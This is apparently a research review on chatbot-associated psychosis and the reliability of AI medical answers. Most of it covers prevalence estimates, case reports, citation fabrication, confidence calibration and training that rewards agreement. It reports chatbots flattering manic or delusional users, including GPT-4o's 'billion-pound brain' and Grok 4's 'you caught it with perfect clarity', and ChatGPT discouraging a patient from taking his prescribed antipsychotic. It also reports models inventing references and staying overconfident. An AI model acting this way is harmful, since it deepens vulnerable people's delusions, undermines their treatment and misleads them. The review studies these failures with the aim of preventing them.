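Both teams could find only cases that a clinician had written down, and the Danish staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls its cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Harmful cases appeared more often in the notes over time, but he attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

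The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients who mention ChatGPT may leave out what they discussed with it. A note that reads "uses ChatGPT in the evenings" would then look harmless. Searches also miss people whose clinicians wrote "the computer" or named a less familiar product, and people who never sought treatment. The Vanderbilt team also excluded people without a psychosis diagnosis, however strange their beliefs had become.

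Clinicians' impressions conflict. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, according to a New York Times survey summarized in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. If one psychologist saw seven in a year, 28 across the whole centre in more than three years looks low.

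The two searches probably miss many cases in which a chatbot was involved, but they may also include some in which it made no difference. A note that a patient got worse while using ChatGPT doesn't show that they would have stayed well without it.

### OpenAI's estimate, and why the figures don't compare

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, put the number at 560,000 people.

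Nobody outside OpenAI can turn this weekly figure into a yearly rate. The yearly rate would be 0.07% if the same people showed signs every week, and about 3.6% (52 × 0.07%) if they were different people each week. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially, and that it accepts some false alarms from its system to catch more real cases.

More importantly, the 0.07% estimate includes signs of illness whatever their cause. A man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and says he is being persecuted while asking about bus times could be included, even if ChatGPT has done him no harm.

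| | Bergson and colleagues | Aarhus University | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 215,712 mental health patients at one US centre | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region | ChatGPT users worldwide |
| Period | December 2022 to April 2026 | September 2022 to June 2025 | One week |
| What counts as a case | Diagnosed psychosis that chatbot use appeared to worsen | Any mental harm that chatbot use might have caused | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
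| Share | 0.013% | 0.07%; 0.02% for delusions alone | 0.07% |

The Danish total happens to match OpenAI's figure, but it includes eating disorders and self-harm and covers almost three years. Bergson and colleagues write that their own 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate. This seems doubtful, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users in a week.

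None of the three gives the risk to a person who uses a chatbot. To calculate it, researchers would need to know how many patients use one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study from a German outpatient clinic, notes that few such estimates exist for clinical populations.

### A manic episode with a transcript

Shah and Morrin describe a patient in London, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and a further liquid dose, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next week he was euphoric, his thoughts raced, and he slept about five hours in total over six nights. He talked at length with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for what he called "post-psychedelic integration", which means making sense of a trip afterwards. By the time his partner and a friend went with him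 to an emergency department, he believed that his brain was rewired and perfect, and that scientists should study its link with AI.

He later gave the psychiatrists a transcript, which continues into his stay in the emergency department. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, it praised his "billion-pound brain". It also suggested branding for publicizing his revelations.

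In some replies, ChatGPT sensibly advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Someone who read only those replies might conclude that it had handled him well.

The replies about his illness were much worse. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT correctly answered that it usually involves a loss of insight, but then took his question as a sign that he still had insight. He was manic at the time. When he asked why he was in hospital, ChatGPT replied that "systems react instead of understand". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and told the doctors that the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

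The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Within two weeks his sleep was normal and his grandiose ideas had faded. He then spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he recovered despite stopping olanzapine against medical advice.

Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The chatbot's effect on his treatment is easier to trace, because he gave its advice as a reason for refusing medication. But he may have had other reasons the first time, since he refused olanzapine again after agreeing to stay off ChatGPT. He says that years of reliable use at home and at work had taught him to trust AI, and that during the episode he "started ignoring all advice from my family, friends, and doctors".

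### A search for a dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman, Ms. A, who had no history of psychosis or mania. She took an antidepressant, and a prescribed stimulant, methylphenidate, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She worked in medicine and understood well how language models work, but still became delusional.

A woman began using GPT-4o after going 36 hours without sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wondered whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. Over another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and described "digital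 resurrection tools" that could let her talk to a lifelike imitation of him. As her conviction grew, it replied, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her.

Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she started using ChatGPT again. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. By then she was using GPT-5, a newer model she found "much harder to manipulate".

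Ms. A's relapse does little to show which suspected cause mattered, because the causes recurred together, as they did for the man in Nepal who became psychotic on two meditation retreats. Both times she was taking a stimulant, sleeping too little and using a chatbot, and the second time she had also just stopped taking an antipsychotic. Her relapse with a less compliant model is slight evidence against flattery as the main cause, but she already had the delusion by then.

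### Who seems most at risk

Early psychosis is the only risk factor supported by data, and those data come from one hospital. Being male is probably not a risk factor, since men made up a smaller share of the Vanderbilt patients who got worse (19 of 28) than of the users who were not harmed (15 of 17).

Sleep loss appears in both case reports above, although it can be a symptom of mania as well as a cause. Drugs are prominent in the published cases too. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports another patient with both chatbot-associated and substance-induced psychosis. At Vanderbilt, however, only one of the 28 had substance-induced psychosis as the main diagnosis, so the published cases may make drugs look more important than they are.

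*Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) adds loneliness, low self-esteem, stress and a lasting tendency towards paranoid thinking to the suspected risk factors. Nobody has measured how much any of these raises the risk. Daniel, the invented user with static in his vision, has several suspected factors: recent LSD use, four hours of sleep a night, and ideas that could be the start of a first episode.

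### Trigger, amplifier or content

The Vanderbilt raters also judged what part the chatbot played, using four categories that Torous and two colleagues had proposed. A catalyst brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. An amplifier worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. A co-author develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. AI is an object when the delusion is about AI itself. The raters found 18 amplifiers, six objects, three catalysts and no co-authors, and one case fitted none of the categories.

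The lack of co-author cases probably reflects the source material. A clinician may note that ChatGPT agreed with a patient, but only the chat log shows a story developing from message to message. The London man's case might be classified as an amplifier case based on his hospital notes, but as a co-author case based on his transcript.

Kumari and Otermans instead group delusions by theme, as grandiose, spiritual, romantic or persecutory. Grouping them this way may help a clinician recognize a case, but it doesn't identify the cause. A woman who believes that a chatbot is a god could have got the idea from its replies or already believed it before the first conversation.

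Sceptics think AI mostly supplies the subject matter of delusions, as earlier technologies did. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a commentary, takes this view, though it accepts that chatbots can collude with a delusion more easily because they are interactive. The best evidence for the sceptics is the Vanderbilt group of 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, which suggests that AI can enter a delusion without a conversation. The London man's drugs and lack of sleep could also explain his mania without the chatbot. But the sceptics' view doesn't easily explain his refusal of treatment, which the chatbot's advice seems to have influenced.

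On the amplifier view, the illness is already under way and the chatbot makes it worse. In both case reports, the chatbot endorsed a belief as it was forming, and later tests show that models also give such replies outside these two cases. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed that online media carried coded messages for him. He improved little in six weeks on an antipsychotic, and during that time he came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot. The timing is consistent with amplification, but also with a worsening illness driving him to the chatbot. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider both directions plausible, and both could occur in the same person.

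The view that chatbots trigger delusions needs evidence from people who were well beforehand. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite press reports of a man with no psychiatric diagnosis who used ChatGPT for his son's schoolwork and became convinced within three weeks that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. A Danish student's case is stronger evidence. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, used no drugs and generally slept about eight hours a night, yet he developed mania with grandiose delusions over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He and his psychiatrists believe that he would not have fallen ill without it. He was also under strain, with a thesis to finish and serious illness in his family.

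A serious objection to such cases is that they could be coincidences. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users when OpenAI made its estimate. If only one in 10,000 adults develops psychosis for the first time each year, about 80,000 of those users would do so even if chatbots were harmless. Some of them would be previously healthy people who had been talking to ChatGPT for weeks.

Amplification is the most plausible explanation for most known cases. Raters also chose this category for nearly two thirds of the Vanderbilt patients, though they worked from other people's notes and used categories that nobody has validated clinically. Chatbots may have made a few people ill who would otherwise have stayed well, but case reports cannot establish that.

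### The study that could decide

Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies that include chat logs, and Kumari and Otermans want research on people with and without a predisposition to psychosis. A study that did both would recruit people before they became ill, some with mild early symptoms and some with none. Participants would share their chat logs and keep a record of sleep and drug use. Every month, a clinician who had not seen the logs would rate how firmly each participant held any unusual beliefs.

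If AI only supplies the content of delusions, a chatbot's replies should not affect how the delusions change, once researchers account for sleep, drugs and earlier symptoms. If chatbots amplify delusions, conviction should rise faster after weeks of agreeable replies than after weeks of cautious ones, mainly in people who already had unusual beliefs. If chatbots trigger psychosis, heavy users with no initial symptoms should develop them more often than similar light users. If illness drives chatbot use, symptoms should increase before time spent chatting does.

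Observational studies would still leave some doubt about cause, because a person developing psychosis may write messages that draw more agreement from the chatbot. According to Petrova, Østergaard therefore also recommends controlled experiments on how a chatbot's behaviour affects symptoms. Giving vulnerable people a more flattering chatbot would be unethical, but researchers could randomly assign half of them a more cautious one than they already use.

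An ordinary research grant could fund a study of whether chatbots amplify the risk of psychosis in people already at high risk. If 10% of such a group would become psychotic within a year, a study with about 200 people in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Testing whether chatbots trigger psychosis in healthy people is far harder, because at one new case per 10,000 people a year, detecting a doubling would take about 235,000 people in each arm. Only a chatbot company or a national health register has data on that many people, and a register would not contain the chat logs.

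## How accurate are models where evidence is thin, and how should they state uncertainty?

If Daniel hears that he may have HPPD, he will soon ask whether it is permanent and whether it is treatable. Researchers have published little on either question. Language models are least reliable on subjects like this, and readers can't tell that from how the answers are worded.

### Why models recall rare facts poorly

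A language model picks up facts while it learns to predict text. A training program compares the model's prediction for the next fragment of a passage with the real one, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real one more likely. A fact that appears in thousands of documents produces thousands of adjustments in the same direction, while one that appears in five documents produces only five, which adjustments for unrelated text can undo. Researchers call these rare facts long-tail knowledge because they form a long, low tail on a graph that ranks facts by frequency.

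According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), when a model has barely learned a fact, the most likely next words are those that usually follow in similar sentences. In the paper's example, a model assumes that a particular person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant, because that is the statistically safe guess. An answer about treating HPPD could similarly make the mistake of recommending what usually helps with anxiety or migraine. Models learn grammar and tone from all their training text, so the wrong answer would be as fluent as a correct one about depression.

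Later stages can make this worse. Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, which can teach a model to hedge or refuse to answer questions about obscure subjects. Many systems exclude very improbable words when they generate text, and this may rule out a correct but rare word. However, larger models retain more rare facts than smaller ones.

### Invented references

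References to nonexistent papers are the easiest errors to count. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews with at least 20 citations each, and published the results as *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They chose three disorders with different amounts of research: depression, binge eating disorder, and body dysmorphic disorder, in which a person is preoccupied with a flaw in their appearance that others barely notice. For each disorder, they requested one general review and one on digital treatments. They then searched for all 176 citations in databases and, if necessary, in the journals.

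| | Depression | Binge eating disorder | Body dysmorphic disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 68 | 60 | 48 |
| Invented | 4 (6%) | 17 (28%) | 14 (29%) |
| Real, with at least one error | 23 (34%) | 17 (28%) | 24 (50%) |
| Correct in every detail | 41 (60%) | 26 (43%) | 10 (21%) |

The paper's abstract gives 20 correct citations for body dysmorphic disorder, but its detailed counts add up to 10, and only a total of 10 reproduces the published test statistic. Citations for the less-studied disorders were therefore even less accurate than the abstract suggests.

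GPT-4o attached digital identifiers to 33 invented papers, and 21 of those identifiers led to real but unrelated articles. Someone who clicked the link and saw a journal page might not check any further.

Six reviews are a small sample, and the results are not entirely consistent. Narrowing the topic to digital treatments raised the fabrication rate for binge eating disorder from 17% to 46%, but for body dysmorphic disorder the narrower review had the lower rate. The study is stronger evidence that models do worse on less-studied disorders than that they do worse on narrower questions.

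GPT-4o is also an old model. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026, all without web search. They cut one reference out of each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55% of replies named a paper that the researchers could not find in any index. For the five models released in 2026, 35% of replies named such a paper, and 32% got every detail of the reference right.

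These rates are not comparable with Linardon and colleagues' figures because the task was harder. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was a known fabrication, so there may have been no obvious paper to name. None of the ten fields was psychiatry. But the results show that newer models still invent references when they work from memory.

Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52% of the requests with a message that it could not supply reliable details. Declining is sensible when a model lacks the information, but only one other model did so more than occasionally. When Opus 4.8 did answer, it invented 21% of its references, so a model that often declines can still give unreliable answers.

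### What web search fixes

Most chatbots can now look things up, which reduces invented information but does not eliminate it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web links that search-connected systems cited. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, so the pages had probably never existed. Medicine was among the worst subjects. On medical questions, 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead, compared with 7% for GPT-5.1 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (all 2025 models).

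Thinly studied topics remain harder for models even with search. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented papers when cardiologists asked several tools for up to ten references. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten papers, all after the eleventh entry and nine of them on a single emerging topic. A request for thirty papers on HPPD treatment would risk more invented papers, since Batool and Morey's review kept only 34 papers after a full search.

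Tools built for medicine can cite sources much more accurately than general chatbots. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a study of questions about a childhood urological operation, reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. DeepSeek, a general-purpose model, had invented 13 of its 39. Not all general chatbots invent so many. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 195 of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, or 7%, were invented, although fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail.

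A real source may not support the sentence that cites it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, on medical questions. The cited page supported 47% of the 12,175 cited statements that could be checked. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. An automated judge did the checking and will have made some mistakes, and a statement can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it.

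### A small literature is easy to contaminate

The value of search also depends on which sources exist. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by looking at screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how her team put out two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The lead author's name meant "lying loser", and the funders included the "Galactic Triad". At least one paper stated that it was made up.

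By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania, a disease Osmanovic Thunström had invented to test AI, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she had expected so few mentions of the disease to disappear without effect. When she described pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and reached bixonimania only after she had ruled out the more likely causes. Many people with a rare condition start from that point. A peer-reviewed journal article later cited the invented disease, which made it look even more real.

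This was a demonstration with a few chatbots in 2024, and it gives no error rate. The preprint server has since removed both papers, and the hoax is now so well known that repeating the test would reveal little. The weakness it exposed is more general, because a single false paper can be the entire literature on a subject that has no sound papers to outweigh it.

Honest mistakes can spread in the same way. A chatbot that relies on how often a figure appears will favour the DSM-5's 4.2% for HPPD over the better estimate of around 1%, because later authors copied the higher figure from the manual. A model can also repeat sources itself. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* found that ChatGPT-5.3 cited the same review under more than half of 15 topics, so its sources were less varied than they appeared.

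Commercial websites can also contaminate chatbots' answers. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that when researchers asked six chatbots about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private providers, in an area where clinics sell stem cell treatments. HPPD could attract similar sellers. A clinic offering brain stimulation could quote Batool and Morey's praise for it and leave out that only two patients had received it.

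### Confidence when the answer is missing

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested whether models indicate when they lack the information to answer a question. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option in each with one stating that there was insufficient information. GPT-4o chose this option for 38% of the questions, the highest share among five models, while GPT-5 chose it for only 19%.

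However, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high stated confidence on only 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. The test is slightly unfair, because a model that can identify the missing right answer could reasonably treat the information as sufficient and the list as faulty. But that would not justify confidence in any of the remaining options.

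On the intact questions, GPT-5's confidence closely matched its accuracy. It reported about 80% confidence and answered 82% to 84% correctly. When the right option was removed, its average confidence was still 69%, but it made the correct choice only 19% of the time. Questions about thin clinical evidence are more like the second set, because the true answer may not be among those a model has learned to choose from. GPT-5 is the most recent model in the test, and newer ones may do better.

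Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to intact questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence barely changed, which they regard as a failure to take uncertainty into account. That seems too harsh, since nothing was missing and accuracy did not fall.

Better calibration cannot make up for missing knowledge. Suppose a system answers only the cases it is most confident about and passes the rest to a specialist. If it would be right in a share *p* of all cases and answers a share *c*, its accuracy on the cases it answers can be at most *p*/*c*, or 100% if *p* is larger than *c*. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies this limit to rare diseases. The best of eight small open models put the correct ultra-rare disease first in 4.6% of cases, compared with around 40% for such models on less rare diseases. Even if that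 model answered only one case in ten and chose those cases perfectly, it would be right in at most 46% of them (4.6/10). Larger DeepSeek models reached 16% to 22% on the ultra-rare diseases, so the limit is much less strict for them.

### Where specialized systems have helped

Training aimed at rare diseases can raise accuracy a good deal. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model, RaDaR, on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 artificial ones that other models wrote from curated disease descriptions. They also ran a randomized trial in which 76 doctors each diagnosed five cases from their own specialty. Doctors who could search the internet were right in 28% of cases, compared with 49% for those who also had RaDaR.

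The researchers also ran RaDaR on the past records of 113 patients who had waited a long time for a diagnosis. For 61% of them, RaDaR's list of up to ten diseases included the final diagnosis at a visit before the one where a doctor first suspected it. A doctor would still have had to pick the right disease from the list, so the time saved in practice would be smaller.

RaDaR also made its users overconfident. When doctors using RaDaR were wrong, they were highly confident in 66% of cases, compared with 27% for doctors using search alone. Given the error rates, about a third of all diagnoses in the RaDaR group were both wrong and highly confident (51% × 66%), compared with about a fifth in the search-only group (72% × 27%). Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. If it holds up, RaDaR helped doctors make many more correct diagnoses but also made them harder to talk out of wrong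 ones. Patients might be more susceptible to this overconfidence because they know less medicine.

The trial shows that AI can help people recognize diseases that are already well described. But the studies that would show whether HPPD is permanent do not exist. More training or a better search can fill gaps in a model's information, but neither can replace missing research, so an answer about whether HPPD is permanent has to make clear that nobody knows.

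### From sources to an answer

When asked about a thinly studied condition, a chatbot should search before writing and take each reference from the database record rather than from memory. Topaz and colleagues recommend copying the whole record because models often name a real paper's first author correctly but invent the others.

The next step is to check that each source exists. Rao and colleagues wrote a program that opens each link and, if the page is missing, looks for it in the Wayback Machine. When models used the program to correct their own answers, dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the check but kept proposing links that had already failed it.

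Each source also has to support the claim attached to it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a way to test this. The model must attach a word-for-word quotation to each clinical claim, a program confirms that the quotation appears in the source, and a second model checks whether the quotation supports the claim. This would catch many of the mismatches found in Google's AI Overviews.

The bixonimania preprints would have passed all of these checks while they were online. The links worked, and a quotation from them would have been accurate. To reject them, a reader would have had to ask what kind of study they described, who took part and how many people there were. Medicine has a standard method for this called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which many guideline groups use to rate the certainty of the evidence for a claim as high, moderate,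 low or very low.

Reviewers first rate evidence about a treatment as high if it comes from randomized trials and low if it comes from other kinds of study. They then lower the rating if the studies have weak methods, disagree with one another, include too few people, involve patients unlike those in question, or seem to be missing unfavourable results. They can also raise it, for example when an effect is very large. The small, uncontrolled trials of clonazepam and clonidine in HPPD would start at low and drop to very low, as would the case reports on lamotrigine. A very low rating means the true effect could be quite different from what the studies found, so a drug with that rating may still work.

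GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. A doctor can firmly advise someone with HPPD to stop taking psychedelics, although no trial has tested this, because stopping has little downside and continuing could make the symptoms worse.

Once a model has graded the evidence, its answer can separate what researchers know from what they suspect and what nobody knows. For example, researchers know that visual disturbances can last for months after someone takes a hallucinogen and that they often clear up. Researchers suspect that clonazepam and clonidine relieve the distress. Nobody knows how long a typical case lasts or what causes the condition.

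Models need help choosing words for these differences. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated predictions and asked them to pick phrases such as "very likely" or "highly uncertain". The models mostly chose the same phrase for the same numbers, but the phrases matched the numbers poorly, especially for uncertainty. Supplying the key statistics in advance did not solve the problem. Designers could avoid this by fixing the wording for each grade, so that "very low" always becomes something like "a few patients improved, but nobody knows whether the drug was the reason".

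Numbers make the words more precise. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research showing that people understand "likely" in widely different ways, but also that many misread bare probabilities. Giving both words and numbers is safer, as in "15 of 23 people, or about two thirds". The denominator matters because "two thirds recovered" could describe a study of 23 people or of 23,000. If the 23 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between 45% and 81%.

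Finally, the model should state what information would change its answer. For Daniel, that includes whether he saw static before he took LSD and whether he feels tired after four hours of sleep.

### Why "consult a doctor" is not enough

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) rates responses from 1 to 5 on how they express uncertainty. False certainty scores 1. Many chatbots deal with uncertainty by telling the user to see a professional, which scores 2 if the advice is generic and ignores the specific uncertainty. Naming the source of the uncertainty scores 3. To score 5, a response must clearly separate established, probable, possible and unresolved conclusions, explain why the doubt exists and, where relevant, suggest a proportionate next step.

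Nobody has yet tested whether different raters would give the same response the same score, or whether higher scores lead to better outcomes for patients. But the low mark for generic hedging is reasonable, especially for rare conditions. The same sentence could follow almost any health question, so the user can't learn from it how much is known or how urgent the problem is. If Daniel follows the advice, he may also see a doctor who has never heard of HPPD and not know what to mention.

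### Two answers to Daniel

Suppose Daniel follows up by asking whether HPPD is permanent and whether it can be treated. A weak answer might read:

> HPPD affects about 4% of people who use hallucinogens, and symptoms usually fade with time. Effective treatments include clonazepam, clonidine and lamotrigine, and many people find that reducing stress also helps. Experiences differ, so it's worth consulting a healthcare professional.

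Most of this has some basis in the literature, which makes it hard for Daniel to fault. But the 4% is the DSM-5's overestimate, and "effective" turns two small trials and some case reports into a settled matter. Nothing in the answer tells him that the evidence is thin. It also accepts that he has HPPD and ignores the two details in his first message that HPPD does not explain. A better answer might read:

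> If this is HPPD, it is probably not permanent. There are drugs to try, though none has good evidence behind it. But HPPD would not explain why you sleep four hours a night, or why you have started to wonder whether the trails carry messages. I urge you to talk to a doctor about those two things today or tomorrow, even if the static bothers you more. One review found 23 published cases of HPPD with enough detail to follow. In 15 of them, the symptoms cleared up within a year after the person stopped taking psychedelics, with or without treatment. A few people had symptoms for more than 20 years. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so the outlook for most people may be better than this. As for treatment, 16 people took clonazepam in one small trial, and eight started clonidine in another. Most improved, but neither trial had a comparison group, so some might have recovered anyway. Clonazepam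 can also cause dependence. Whatever you decide about medication, I urge you not to take any more psychedelics. To help narrow this down, did you ever see static before you took LSD, and are you exhausted or full of energy after four hours of sleep?

The urgent part comes first because Daniel may stop reading once he has his answer about the static. The figures come next, each with the number of people it is based on. The reply says "probably" because 23 published cases don't justify a stronger word. Daniel's answers to the closing questions could change the advice. Static that was there before the LSD would make HPPD less likely, and feeling full of energy after so little sleep would raise the suspicion of mania.

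The better answer is about five times as long as the weak one, which is a real drawback for someone reading at three in the morning. A chatbot could send only the first paragraph and offer the rest.

### Could honesty about uncertainty do harm?

If Butler and colleagues are right that fear keeps HPPD going, telling Daniel that some cases last 20 years could make his symptoms worse. Hearing that nobody knows what causes the trails could also encourage a delusion, because someone in early psychosis who wants an explanation may decide that he knows the cause.

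Hardly anyone has studied how patients react to such answers. Zhan and colleagues searched for studies of language models that inform people with rare diseases and found 12 up to March 2026. Eight measured accuracy, and only one looked at whether the communication was effective. They stress that telling someone they have a rare disease means explaining what is unknown as well as what is known, but this is a principle of good practice, not a finding about its effects.

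The indirect evidence is mixed. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe the alarm in 2015, when the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified processed meat as a cause of cancer. They blame the failure to explain how much eating it raises the risk. In that case, leaving out the number seems to have frightened people more than giving it would have. They also cite a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. Some chatbots may already withhold figures from frightened people, though nobody has shown that this protects them.

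False certainty can also do harm. If a chatbot tells Daniel that the static usually fades and it is still there a year later, he may conclude that he is damaged, or stop trusting the chatbot, including its advice to see a doctor. The doctors in the RaDaR trial show how easily people become confident in a wrong answer that a machine helped them reach.

On balance, it seems better to tell people about the uncertainty, but to specify which explanations researchers are considering. "Nobody knows what causes this" leaves room for any theory, including that the visual trails carry a message. A model could instead say that researchers disagree about whether LSD disturbs the cells that filter visual signals or whether anxious attention makes ordinary visual noise stand out. That is just as honest, and neither explanation involves a message. It may help someone who is still wondering, but someone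 already certain that the trails are speaking to him is unlikely to give up the belief because of a better account of the visual system.

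## Why do models come to endorse grandiose or paranoid beliefs?

Good information about HPPD will not help Daniel much if the chatbot also agrees that the trails carry messages. ChatGPT similarly praised the London man's "billion-pound brain" during a manic episode. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from how companies train chatbots and partly from how a long conversation shapes each new reply.

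### Training that rewards agreement

A chatbot can learn to agree with users from the same human ratings that can teach it to hedge, because training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If raters score agreeable replies slightly higher on average, many small adjustments will make agreement more common, even if nobody instructs the model to agree.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains why raters would favour such replies. People prefer information that supports their beliefs, and they lean towards comforting conclusions. A score also records only a person's immediate reaction to a reply. A man who thinks he has disproved relativity may enjoy an enthusiastic reply, but his score will not reflect what happens if he later leaves his job to work on the theory. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to judging scientists by their citation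 counts, which are related to the quality of their work but are not the same thing.

Companies also train chatbots to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

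Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions range from 4.9 to 8.6, so the abstract seems to describe the worst conditions.

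To check whether extra training alone had damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the damage. A company that ran only standard tests would have missed the problem, because the warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics.

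All five models date from 2024, and a wrong belief about a capital city is very different from a delusion. Ibrahim and colleagues also don't settle whether better training could make a model both warm and accurate, perhaps by using examples of skilled therapists who disagree kindly. But the warm models were least accurate when users expressed sadness and stated a false belief, and people in distress often do both.

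### How a conversation builds on itself

A chatbot computes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Suppose the chatbot has already agreed that the trails mean something, and Daniel then asks which one matters most. A reply that builds on that idea fits the preceding text better than one that rejects it.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) includes examples from real transcripts. In one, a user noticed that an event they remembered involving a car had never happened, and wondered whether something had implanted the memory as a "vestibule vision" from outside reality. Grok 4 replied, "you caught it with perfect clarity", and said the vision had prepared the user's feelings. The false memory became another part of the user's story instead of a reason to doubt all of it.

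Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, but this does not reliably keep them from endorsing grandiose or paranoid beliefs. A user told one of the Qwen models that she wanted to travel the world telling people how her AI companion had come into being. In its reasoning, the model treated the conversation as creative role-play, though she may not have regarded any of it as fiction. It wrote that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", then answered as a being born for her mission.

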